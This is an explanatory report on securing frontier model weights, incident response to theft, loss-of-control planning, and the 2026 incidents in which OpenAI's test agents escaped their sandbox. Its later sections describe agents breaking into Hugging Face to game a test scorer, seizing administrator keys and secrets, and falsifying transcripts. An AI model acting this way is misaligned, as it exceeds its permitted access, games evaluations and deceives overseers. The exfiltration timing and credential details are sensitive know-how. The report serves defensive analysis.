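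Suppliers were another weak point. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a platform to obtain a key to unreleased models, including Mythos Preview. They could use the models for about two weeks before Anthropic learned of the misuse and ended their access within 90 minutes. Anthropic reported that nobody had reached the weights, so its controls on them may have held.

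All this evidence comes from the company being assessed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for disclosing so much alarming detail, assuming it did not silently leave out the worst.

### Was Anthropic meeting its own standard?

Habryka's forum post of November 2025 argued that it probably was not. The argument concerns the cloud companies that run Claude for Anthropic, and it has four steps:

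1. ASL-3 promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and nothing in the list exempts those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so copies of its weights must be in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or redirecting a new installation to a different server.
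4. A competent team with such access could read the weights from a machine's memory, because ordinary data centres lack the protections that would prevent it.

The second step is a strong inference from public product pages. The fourth is consistent with the weaknesses in current chips that the SL5 draft describes. The third is the least certain. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof access logs at these sites, but had no inside information.

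Habryka also considered whether the exclusion for about ten groups with state-level resources could apply. It seemed not to, because a host with physical access would not need an undisclosed software flaw, and because a list that included such companies would soon exceed ten.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its deployments, including those in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. When Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's support, Clinton answered that the May 2025 change on sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

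Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He thought "insider" naturally includes people at a partner company with authorised access, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from business partners. Habryka answered that almost everyone else, including several people with a security background, took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider reading would increase the excluded group from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partners had authorised access.

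He later clarified that he considered partner employees in scope if they could physically reach a machine but were not authorised to use the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them. Habryka doubted this, and the exchange ended there.

Habryka has the better case on the wording, because the policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers and few readers would guess that a rival's executive counts as an insider. Outsiders cannot settle the factual question, because the answer depends on contracts, logs and hardware at the cloud companies. The practical danger may be small. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider such a theft worth attempting within the next year, and did not think Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

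The dispute also matters for custody, because a developer that runs its model on other companies' machines relies partly on those companies' honesty and competence to keep control of the copies. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next policy. Version 3.4 refers to the ASL-3 protections but does not repeat the list of attackers or define an insider.

### Why companies hold back

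Stronger security slows research, and a company that slows down may lose its lead. Suppose one developer needs ten months to finish its next model and a rival needs twelve. If isolating the weights reduces the first developer's pace by 20%, it will need twelve and a half months and finish second. Rosen told the Financial Times that isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and limits on staff access would make adjusting and improving models slower, at a real economic cost.

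Growth also adds to the risk of theft, because each new cloud partner brings not only computing power and customers but more sites where a thief could look for a copy of the weights.

Anthropic gives competition as the reason for the changes in version 3. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. This argument has some force against a unilateral pause, but less against spending more on security, because a six-month lead is worth little if a state copies the model in the first week without paying for the research. A developer concerned about competition should therefore treat part of its security spending as spending to keep its lead.

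Supporters of light regulation go further and argue that companies already have every reason to protect themselves. Arnold (2025) disputes this in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so a company that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late. He also considers Anthropic's proposal for mandatory transparency inadequate, because publishing a plan does not stop a spy. Nevo's point that a company bears only part of the damage from a theft supports Arnold's position.

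Conditional promises do not ensure that any developer builds SL4, because every company can keep its promise while waiting for the others. Anthropic has promised to match strict competitors if all of them are strict. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework included a similar reservation that its adoption might depend on what other developers did.

A common minimum standard for security would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, at least among the companies it binds. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers should do much more and that the law should require it. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough. Such a rule might not cover foreign competitors, and a badly written one could keep outdated measures in use. But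 SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code still largely let developers decide how much protection to provide.

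## How is access cut off, and evidence kept, during an incident?

A developer that suspects someone is copying a model has to cut off the intruder's access quickly while keeping evidence of what the intruder did. Ordinary security practice covers most of this work. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance. It leaves out detailed instructions because these change too often and differ too much between organisations. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) is more specific about evidence, and its principles still hold despite its age. Neither work deals with model weights, so some of the details below are inferences from general practice.

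### The order of work

1. Monitoring software detects something unusual, such as a server that is sending out far more data than normal. Staff check whether it is an attack, since many anomalies have innocent causes.
2. The developer puts one person in charge, the incident lead, who assigns the work and protects the records.
3. Staff preserve what will vanish first, mainly the contents of the affected machines' memory.
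4. They isolate the machines by blocking their network connections, but leave the power on.
5. They revoke every credential that the intruder has or may have.
6. They replace the keys that protect the weights.
7. They verify that the intruder has gone, and search machines that showed no sign of trouble as well.
8. They restore the systems from clean backups and reopen access.

The incident lead needs the authority to shut down a service that customers pay for, at any hour, without first reaching the chief executive. If the suspect is an employee, the lead should also come from outside the suspect's team and use a channel the suspect cannot read.

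Preserving a server's memory can conflict with isolating the server when weights are already leaving it. Suppose the server has two terabytes of memory and staff can copy one gigabyte per second. Copying takes about 33 minutes, and in that time another 250 gigabytes could leave over a connection of one gigabit per second. Brezinski and Killalea list closing off outside connections before collecting evidence, but they warn that disconnecting a machine may trigger a "deadman switch", a program that wipes the evidence when it loses the network. Staff could instead slow the connection to one megabit per second, which would cut the loss during copying to 250 megabytes, though a well-written wiping program might react to that too.

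Many developers run their models in other companies' data centres. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising cloud providers to contain certain kinds of incident automatically. Without this authorisation, a developer with several providers might have to phone each one while the weights are still being copied.

Pressure to restore service makes it easy to cut verification short. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search may let an intruder stay active indefinitely on unmonitored machines. They add that if the attacker is very sophisticated, an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system. Replacement could take months for a developer with thousands of scarce AI chips.

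### Why revoking one credential may leave others working

A single break-in can expose several kinds of credential, and each can outlast an attempt to cut off access.

| Credential | What it is | How access can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a person enters to log in | Sessions that began with the old password may continue after the person changes it |
| Session token | A string of characters that a system issues after login, so that the user need not log in again for every request | The token may work until it expires, even if the account no longer exists |
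| Service key | A long-lived secret that identifies one program to another | Disabling an employee's account does not affect a key the employee has copied |
| Certificate | A file, signed by a trusted authority, that ties a machine or person to a cryptographic key | A system that does not check for cancelled certificates accepts it until its expiry date |

Many services issue two tokens at login. The access token lets the user into the service, and the refresh token obtains a new access token when the old one expires. Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default, and Microsoft says its refresh tokens last 14 days or more. A thief who has copied both can therefore keep access for weeks if the developer only waits for the access token to expire.

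Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has similar gaps. Its temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can add a rule that rejects all temporary credentials issued before a chosen time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that this forces legitimate users to log in again but has no effect on long-term keys. AWS's *Revoke user access* warns that even after a user's account is disabled, someone with an open session can keep taking on new roles, which are sets of permissions, until an administrator removes the person's access.

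An intruder may also have created new accounts or keys during the break-in, so staff need to look for recent additions. They need to cancel all the credentials the intruder might hold at about the same time, because cancelling them one by one would alert the intruder, who could then switch to another.

Replacing the keys that encrypt the weights protects only the copies the developer still has. Staff create a new key, re-encrypt the files with it, check that no backup or evidence depends on the old key, and then destroy the old key. An intruder who has already copied an encrypted file and its key can still decrypt that copy. If the intruder still controls the system that manages the keys, the new key is compromised as soon as staff create it, so staff have to isolate that system before replacing the keys.

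### How much could leave in 90 minutes?

The following assumptions are hypothetical, but the token lifetime matches a common default:

- a thief copies a two-terabyte model at a steady one gigabit per second;
- the developer detects this after 30 minutes and immediately stops issuing tokens;
- the thief obtained a fresh 60-minute token just before that;
- the storage system accepts a token until it expires;
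- nobody blocks the connection, and there is no egress limit.

The amount copied is:

data copied = (detection time + remaining token life) × transfer rate

The thief has 90 minutes. At one gigabit per second, that is enough time to copy 675 gigabytes, about a third of the model.

| Detection time | Remaining token life | Data copied | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12 hours | 2,000 GB | All of it, after 4.4 hours |
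| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 675 GB | 34% |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 338 GB | 17% |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 263 GB | 13% |
| 30 minutes | None | 225 GB | 11% |
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 488 GB | 24% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 75 GB | 4% |

Shortening the token's lifetime from 60 minutes to 15 halves the loss. Going from 15 minutes to five saves only another 75 gigabytes, because most of the loss then happens before anyone notices the theft. A developer with short-lived tokens should therefore focus on detecting theft faster.

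The 60-minute case assumes the worst timing. If the thief's token has on average half its life left, the expected loss falls to 450 gigabytes. But if the engineer on duty spends 20 minutes looking for someone to approve the shutdown, the worst case rises to 825 gigabytes. A thief who first shrinks the model to one terabyte, with some loss of quality, could take two thirds of it in 90 minutes. Part of a model is unlikely to run properly, but a thief with another credential could come back for the rest.

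Programs using five-minute tokens must renew them 12 times as often as one-hour tokens, and work stops within minutes if the login service fails. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. Its login system can now notify certain services when an administrator disables an account or revokes its tokens. The notice usually takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, so security depends on the notice arriving.

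This scheme does not treat every change as an urgent event. Removing someone from a group of authorised users may not take effect for up to a day, so an administrator also needs to revoke the person's sessions. Guest accounts do not get the faster treatment, which matters for a developer that gives contractors guest access.

Blocking the network connection after 30 minutes would have ended the copying however long the token remained valid. Revocation matters most when staff don't yet know which route the thief is using, or when they can't block that route without stopping the service for everyone.

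### Evidence that will hold up later

Investigators copy memory first because its contents change constantly and are lost when the power goes off. It can contain the intruder's running programs, open network connections and decryption keys. Disks keep their contents much longer, and archived backups longer still. Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting a machine down before staff have finished collecting evidence, because the intruder may have altered the shutdown routine to destroy that evidence. They also advise investigators to bring their own tools on read-only media, since an intruder may have tampered with the programs on the machine.

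The memory of a server that runs a model may hold the decrypted weights and users' conversations. If investigators copy that memory, they may therefore create another copy of the model, which needs the same protection as the original. Confidential computing makes the investigation harder, because hardware that hides its memory from a hostile host may also hide it from investigators.

Investigators copy each disk bit for bit and analyse a second copy, because opening a file can change the record of when it was last used. They compute a hash of each item when they collect it and store the hashes where an intruder cannot edit them.

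Logs need protection before an incident begins. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly sending them from other systems to a few log servers, so a machine's logs survive if an intruder wipes it. Write-once storage adds protection because it accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions to old ones for a fixed period.

An administrator who controls the log servers may be able to stop new entries or delete all the logs. The developer should keep a copy with someone outside that administrator's control, such as an outside law firm or a separate company with its own administrators. If the logs are too sensitive to share, the developer can send the outsider a hash of them every hour. The hashes would reveal later tampering but could not restore missing entries.

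Investigators also have to record how far each machine's clock differs from standard time. In the 90-minute example, a clock ten minutes wrong could make it appear that the thief obtained the last token after the developer had stopped issuing them.

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and how they showed it to be unchanged. Under Brezinski and Killalea's guide, it covers:

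- who discovered and collected the evidence, where and when;
- who handled or examined it;
- who had custody in each period, and how they stored it;
- when and how it passed from one person to the next.

A typical entry might record that an investigator copied a server's memory at 03:40, computed the copy's hash, and gave the sealed drive to a colleague at 05:10. The colleague would compute the hash again before signing for the drive.

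Nelson and colleagues say these formal procedures may not be worthwhile for every incident, since most malware cases, for example, never reach a court. But a suspected theft of weights justifies them from the first hour, because nobody can recreate the record later.

### Cutting off an intruder or watching

Immediate isolation limits the damage, but it also shows the intruder that the developer has noticed. If the intruder has a second way in, staff may close the one they know about and miss the other. If they watch for a while first, they might discover more accounts, accomplices or stolen credentials.

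Nelson and colleagues recognise both needs. They mention redirecting an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can observe them, and advise consulting lawyers first. They warn that delaying the cutoff can be dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or break into other systems.

When an intruder is after model weights, the case for cutting off access is stronger than the case for continuing to watch. An intruder copying weights at one gigabit per second takes 75 gigabytes every ten minutes, which the developer can never recover. Watching is easier to justify while the intruder is still far from the weights, or if staff can replace the real files with fake ones. Staff can also keep the intruder's session open but block every route by which weights could leave.

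An incident lead should not have to work out the policy on surveillance versus interdiction during a theft. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists the choice between them among nine topics that an AI incident policy should settle. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies.

### Deleting a dangerous model or keeping it

If the model is the source of the danger, the developer may also consider deleting it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes measures ranging from blocking particular users to destroying the model and its components. In between, a developer can limit how often people use the model, switch off features or prohibit some applications.

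Deleting a model leaves thieves nothing to steal from the developer and removes the temptation to redeploy it under commercial pressure. But it also destroys what investigators need to find out what went wrong. Brennen points out that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and recommends deciding before deployment what to do with each system during that time. Researchers may need to run the model again to reproduce the behaviour, check whether a sister model has the same fault, or develop a test for it. If a thief already has a copy, deleting the developer's copies would leave defenders with nothing to study.

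A hash and a set of logs are safer to keep than the weights. The hash can prove which version was running, and the logs can show what it did that day, but testing how the model would respond to a new question requires the weights.

Deletion is irreversible, so the sensible first step is to take the model out of service and keep only one or two copies. The developer could encrypt these and store them offline, divide the key among people who report to different managers, and set a date for deciding whether to delete the copies. If the developer could not protect even one copy, for instance because it suspected its own security staff, this arrangement would be unsafe, and deleting the model or transferring it to somebody else would be easier to justify.

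### Plans for AI systems outside human control

In a loss-of-control incident, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and they may work faster than the developer's staff and copy themselves to other machines. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among governments and companies on the warning signs. The report calls for escalation protocols, regular exercises, and rapid, flexible containment measures. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

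*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three severity classes. In Class 0, the response disrupts at most a single data centre. Class 1 justifies shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 justifies widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure, including power. These shutdowns could harm billions of people and would be defensible only to prevent an even worse outcome.

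The response depends on the cause. For accidents, such as automated systems that drive one another out of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Against a system that actively resists control, officials would approve increasingly severe measures one at a time and keep each in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

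A developer could use a circuit-breaker against human thieves too. A device that blocks outgoing traffic once 50 gigabytes have left would stop our thief in less than seven minutes, without waiting for anyone to read an alert. It would also interrupt some legitimate transfers, and the right limit depends on how much data normally leaves.

Gruetzemacher separates containment from "threat neutralization", which must come before anyone lifts the restrictions. A contained system might already have hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that restarts it when it appears from the news that the emergency is over. This scenario is hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies to a human intruder who leaves a hidden account behind.

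The three classes only partly fill the gap that Somani and colleagues identified. They sort incidents by how drastic a response each deserves, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework. An engineer who sees a model behaving strangely could not tell from the classes alone whether to call a colleague or the government. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants in crisis exercises there also asked for escalation thresholds agreed in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that official Chinese guidelines for generative AI services define four levels of severity, but that Chinese measures so far mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

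Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, concentrates on who should decide. The forum post, which its author labels an early-stage proposal, divides the response into four periods:

- up to hour 6, the developer secures logs, records model versions and pauses access where possible;
- up to hour 24, it writes a preliminary report, and an independent evaluator checks the evidence;
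- up to hour 48, experts assess the danger and government officials decide what to do;
- up to hour 72, the authorities and the developer tell the public what it needs to know.

Xiyue mainly argues that a developer should not certify its own account of an incident because, although it has the best evidence, it also has strong commercial reasons to reach a reassuring conclusion. NIST's guidance leaves most decisions with the organisation under attack. That is reasonable for an ordinary break-in, where the victim wants the intruder out, but it works less well if the developer would have to admit that its most valuable product is dangerous.

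The timetable is too slow for containment, because the thief in the example could copy the whole model within the first six hours. The developer must therefore be able to cut access on its own, and the outside evaluator can then start on the evidence. Xiyue also accepts that developers, evaluators and officials need secure channels and agreed powers before an incident, which are the hardest to set up. Of these plans, only NIST's draws on long experience with real incidents, and that experience is mostly with ordinary computer systems.

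### When a developer must tell the authorities

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
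| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The Californian deadlines come from the text of SB 53, as reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but in the urgent case the developer must inform an appropriate authority, which can be a police force or public safety agency. The statute counts the 15 days from discovery of the incident, although a California State Assembly committee analysis described them as running from the incident itself. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft alone does not start the 15 days.

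New York adopted the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 and kept the shorter 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before that amendment, Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the period starts when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred. Under such a rule, a slow investigation delays the report. The report can be brief. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents.

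The EU deadlines, as Zhang and colleagues summarise them, come from the voluntary code of practice. A theft of weights would most naturally fall under serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to delay.

A transfer that takes less than five hours would be over long before even the 24-hour deadline. Prompt reports, including voluntary ones, can still help authorities warn other developers, look for the stolen copy and secure evidence before it disappears. The public will get less information than the authorities, and will get it later. California's emergency office has until 1 January 2027 to send the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

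## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the response?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find ways to cheat on the test. They also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Both companies published timelines, and OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records, so the public can follow this response unusually closely. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

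### How long each response took

The table gives times in UTC. The software store is an internal server from which OpenAI's agents could install programs. The Anthropic case, described earlier, is the contractors' use of Mythos Preview and other unreleased models.

| Systems affected | Access began | Staff noticed | Access ended | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software store, first takeover | 26 June | An alert on 27 June, the takeover itself on 5 July | 5 July | By 5 August |
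| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | By 13 July | 13 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI's software store and connected systems, second takeover | 13 July, 08:46 | 19 July, 12:03 | Responders began stopping the tests on 19 July at 17:37 | By 5 August |
| Anthropic's unreleased models | April | About two weeks later | Within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it | By 14 August |

Where the dates allow a comparison, responders took much longer to recognise the problem than to act on it. OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over the software store for nine days before responders realised this and, the same day, took the store offline.

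None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights. The agents were looking for information about a test, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A careful spy would avoid that much traffic. The table also includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so a skilled thief might stay hidden for longer than these figures suggest.

The intervals still allow a rough comparison with the time a theft would take. On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between OpenAI's alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. A thief could copy the hypothetical two-terabyte model from earlier sections in less time than that, 4.4 hours, over a connection of one gigabit per second. With an egress limit of one megabit per second, the thief would have copied only about 2.5 gigabytes before responders acted.

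### How Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face could have detected it sooner. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's 27 July report on the company blog of noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not raise their priority or connect them at the time.

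The timing may have made this worse, since about two thirds of the recorded actions took place on the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The security team cut network access on 13 July. The company then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to the police before it knew who was responsible.

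Controls already in place limited some of the damage. They blocked 84 operations against the systems that stored credentials and keys, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents still got into one stored record that contained 136 keys.

### The warnings OpenAI did not act on

As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Its own report describes three occasions on which staff saw part of the problem:

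- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. They found that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
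- **5 July:** responders investigated a crash of the software store and found that agents had taken it over.

The technical work on 5 July was sound. Staff took the store offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But the managers in charge of incident response did not realise that agents were coordinating with one another, and the responders removed one route to the internet without establishing whether the agents could find another. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store had come online.

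OpenAI has since changed its rule for doubtful cases. Automated monitors now examine the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims for them to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page a responder at any hour. If the teams on call cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would stop a test if nobody answers the alert.

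This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June better than faster alerts would, because the alert arrived that day but staff decided to let the test continue. The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. Pausing the tests 30 minutes after the 12:03 alert would have been more than two hours before agents read hundreds of OpenAI's stored secrets. This assumes that staff could have identified and stopped the right tests, and OpenAI was still building a tool for that in August.

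OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have warned its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim when it already understood the incident, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's planned remedies. The rule will also cause unnecessary pauses, so its value depends on whether managers follow it when an important test is running late.

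### How the companies discovered that they were investigating the same attack

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

The two companies discovered by accident that their incidents were connected. After its alert on 19 July, OpenAI examined an account on an outside service where the agents had stored files, and found Hugging Face credentials there. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's software store and the same outside account. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

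A week passed between the end of the intrusion and the discovery of its source. Hugging Face's first public notice did not include server names or accounts that other companies could look for in their logs. The company may have had good reasons for leaving them out, since publishing such details can help an intruder hide. If security teams had exchanged these details privately, they might have identified OpenAI as the source sooner. That would have mattered because agents took further control of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, three days after the notice.

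### What the agents' access to stored secrets meant for revocation

At 14:43 on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from a service that stored them for OpenAI's systems. These included the master keys of the software store and credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Keeping secrets in one place makes them easier to protect and replace, but a single powerful credential may then expose all of them. If each secret took ten minutes to replace, replacing 956 would take about 160 hours. Some replacements would also interrupt programs that still used the old secret. OpenAI's report gives no date by which the company had replaced them all.

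The monitoring credentials are a particular concern because an intruder who holds them might be able to see what the defenders see or interfere with their alerts. A developer should therefore keep the credentials for its security tools separate from those for the systems they monitor.

Another theft shows why revoking individual credentials may not be enough. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the software store used to sign administrators' credentials. Anyone with such a key can issue new credentials that the system accepts, so cancelling the old ones does not keep an intruder out. OpenAI did not notice the theft. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the stolen material where the earlier agents had left it and used it to regain administrator access.

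In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. They also began a full rebuild of the affected group of servers. One of the accounts had existed for about eight hours, more than seven of them after responders began stopping the tests.

Some of the credentials the agents used were already public. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a dataset that anyone could read. A hosting company can reduce this risk by searching its own public pages for tokens and cancelling any it finds.

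### How OpenAI locked down the research model

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's handling of the model's weights is probably the closest public example of the first steps in a transfer of custody. The company moved the saved versions of the model and closely related models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that encrypted them.

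OpenAI took several days to shut down the models. By 23 July, three days after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, staff had reported that all work with this family of models had stopped and that they had locked down the weights. But OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the main model to 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used version from the same family. Even a developer that controls its own systems can overlook a copy, so a supervisor would have to check the developer's list of copies independently.

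No outsider appears to have verified the lockdown. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. This restriction made the model safer to keep but prevented the investigators from testing how it would behave under other conditions.

### Which records survived

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Much of this evidence came from outside its own network, according to the company's account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents had used a rented machine on another company's cloud service as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Investigators then matched these logs with records from Hugging Face's own systems. Without the logs from the rented machine, the reconstruction would probably have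 been much less complete.

The agents had encoded much of their traffic, which made exposed credentials hard to find in the logs. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets in the logs, and investigators found the rest after they worked out how to decode the data. A company that relied on the simple search would have missed most of the exposed credentials, so Hugging Face was sensible to replace additional credentials as a precaution.

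OpenAI's handling of the evidence from early July is less clear. According to OpenAI's report, staff preserved the software store's contents when they took it offline on 5 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. By that account, the company deleted the agents' messages after the crash. Both statements can be true if OpenAI kept a copy and cleared the working system.

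The agents could also alter the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined recorded actions that differed from what the agent had done. All the examples they found were small tests, and the changes were aimed at deceiving the test's automatic scorer rather than human investigators. But the investigators could not rule out subtler changes, so logs need to be out of reach of a developer's own agents as well as intruders.

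### What access the outside investigators had

Hugging Face's forensic specialists and the US security company CrowdStrike, which helped OpenAI validate its findings, both worked for companies involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues were more independent because they took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. On the first visit they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this selection might be incomplete, OpenAI gave them another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. These included the agents' private reasoning. They also received the contents of the main message board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

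To test whether this larger collection was complete, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this sample, they estimated that the collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the collection captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

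About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject them. Hugging Face had earlier concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

Several restrictions limited what the investigators could establish:

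- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, so they did not examine the warnings in May or the events of 19 July.
- They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and depended on staff to supply data.
- They did not assess the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms.

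Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the cuts they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but a body with a legal right to the evidence would not face the same pressure.

The three researchers could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Agents based on the same model had taken part in the attack. The AI analysts made mistakes, sometimes described malicious behaviour too favourably, and could in principle have lied. The researchers checked some of the work by hand but had to trust much of it.

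Because of these limits, the report is much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI responded well. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to trace the causes of such behaviour in a model's training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

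### How the public accounts changed

Hugging Face published its first notice three days after it cut off the agents, and said it was still assessing the effect on customers. In its fuller report of 27 July, the company added that the agents had reached source code and an internal database. The only customer content it listed was five datasets apparently connected to the hacking tests. OpenAI's August report gave more detail, including that agents had downloaded four private code repositories.

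Hugging Face also corrected its second report. According to Dubach, it clarified that the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, but that the agents had been inside its own systems for about two and a half. On 30 July, it corrected its description of the outside machine and described the contents of the five datasets more cautiously.

Such corrections are normal when a company publishes before finishing its investigation, and waiting would have left users unaware that they should replace their credentials. Fireworks, by contrast, took almost five weeks to correct its reassuring first report. Early notices are most useful when they distinguish what investigators have ruled out from what they have not yet checked.

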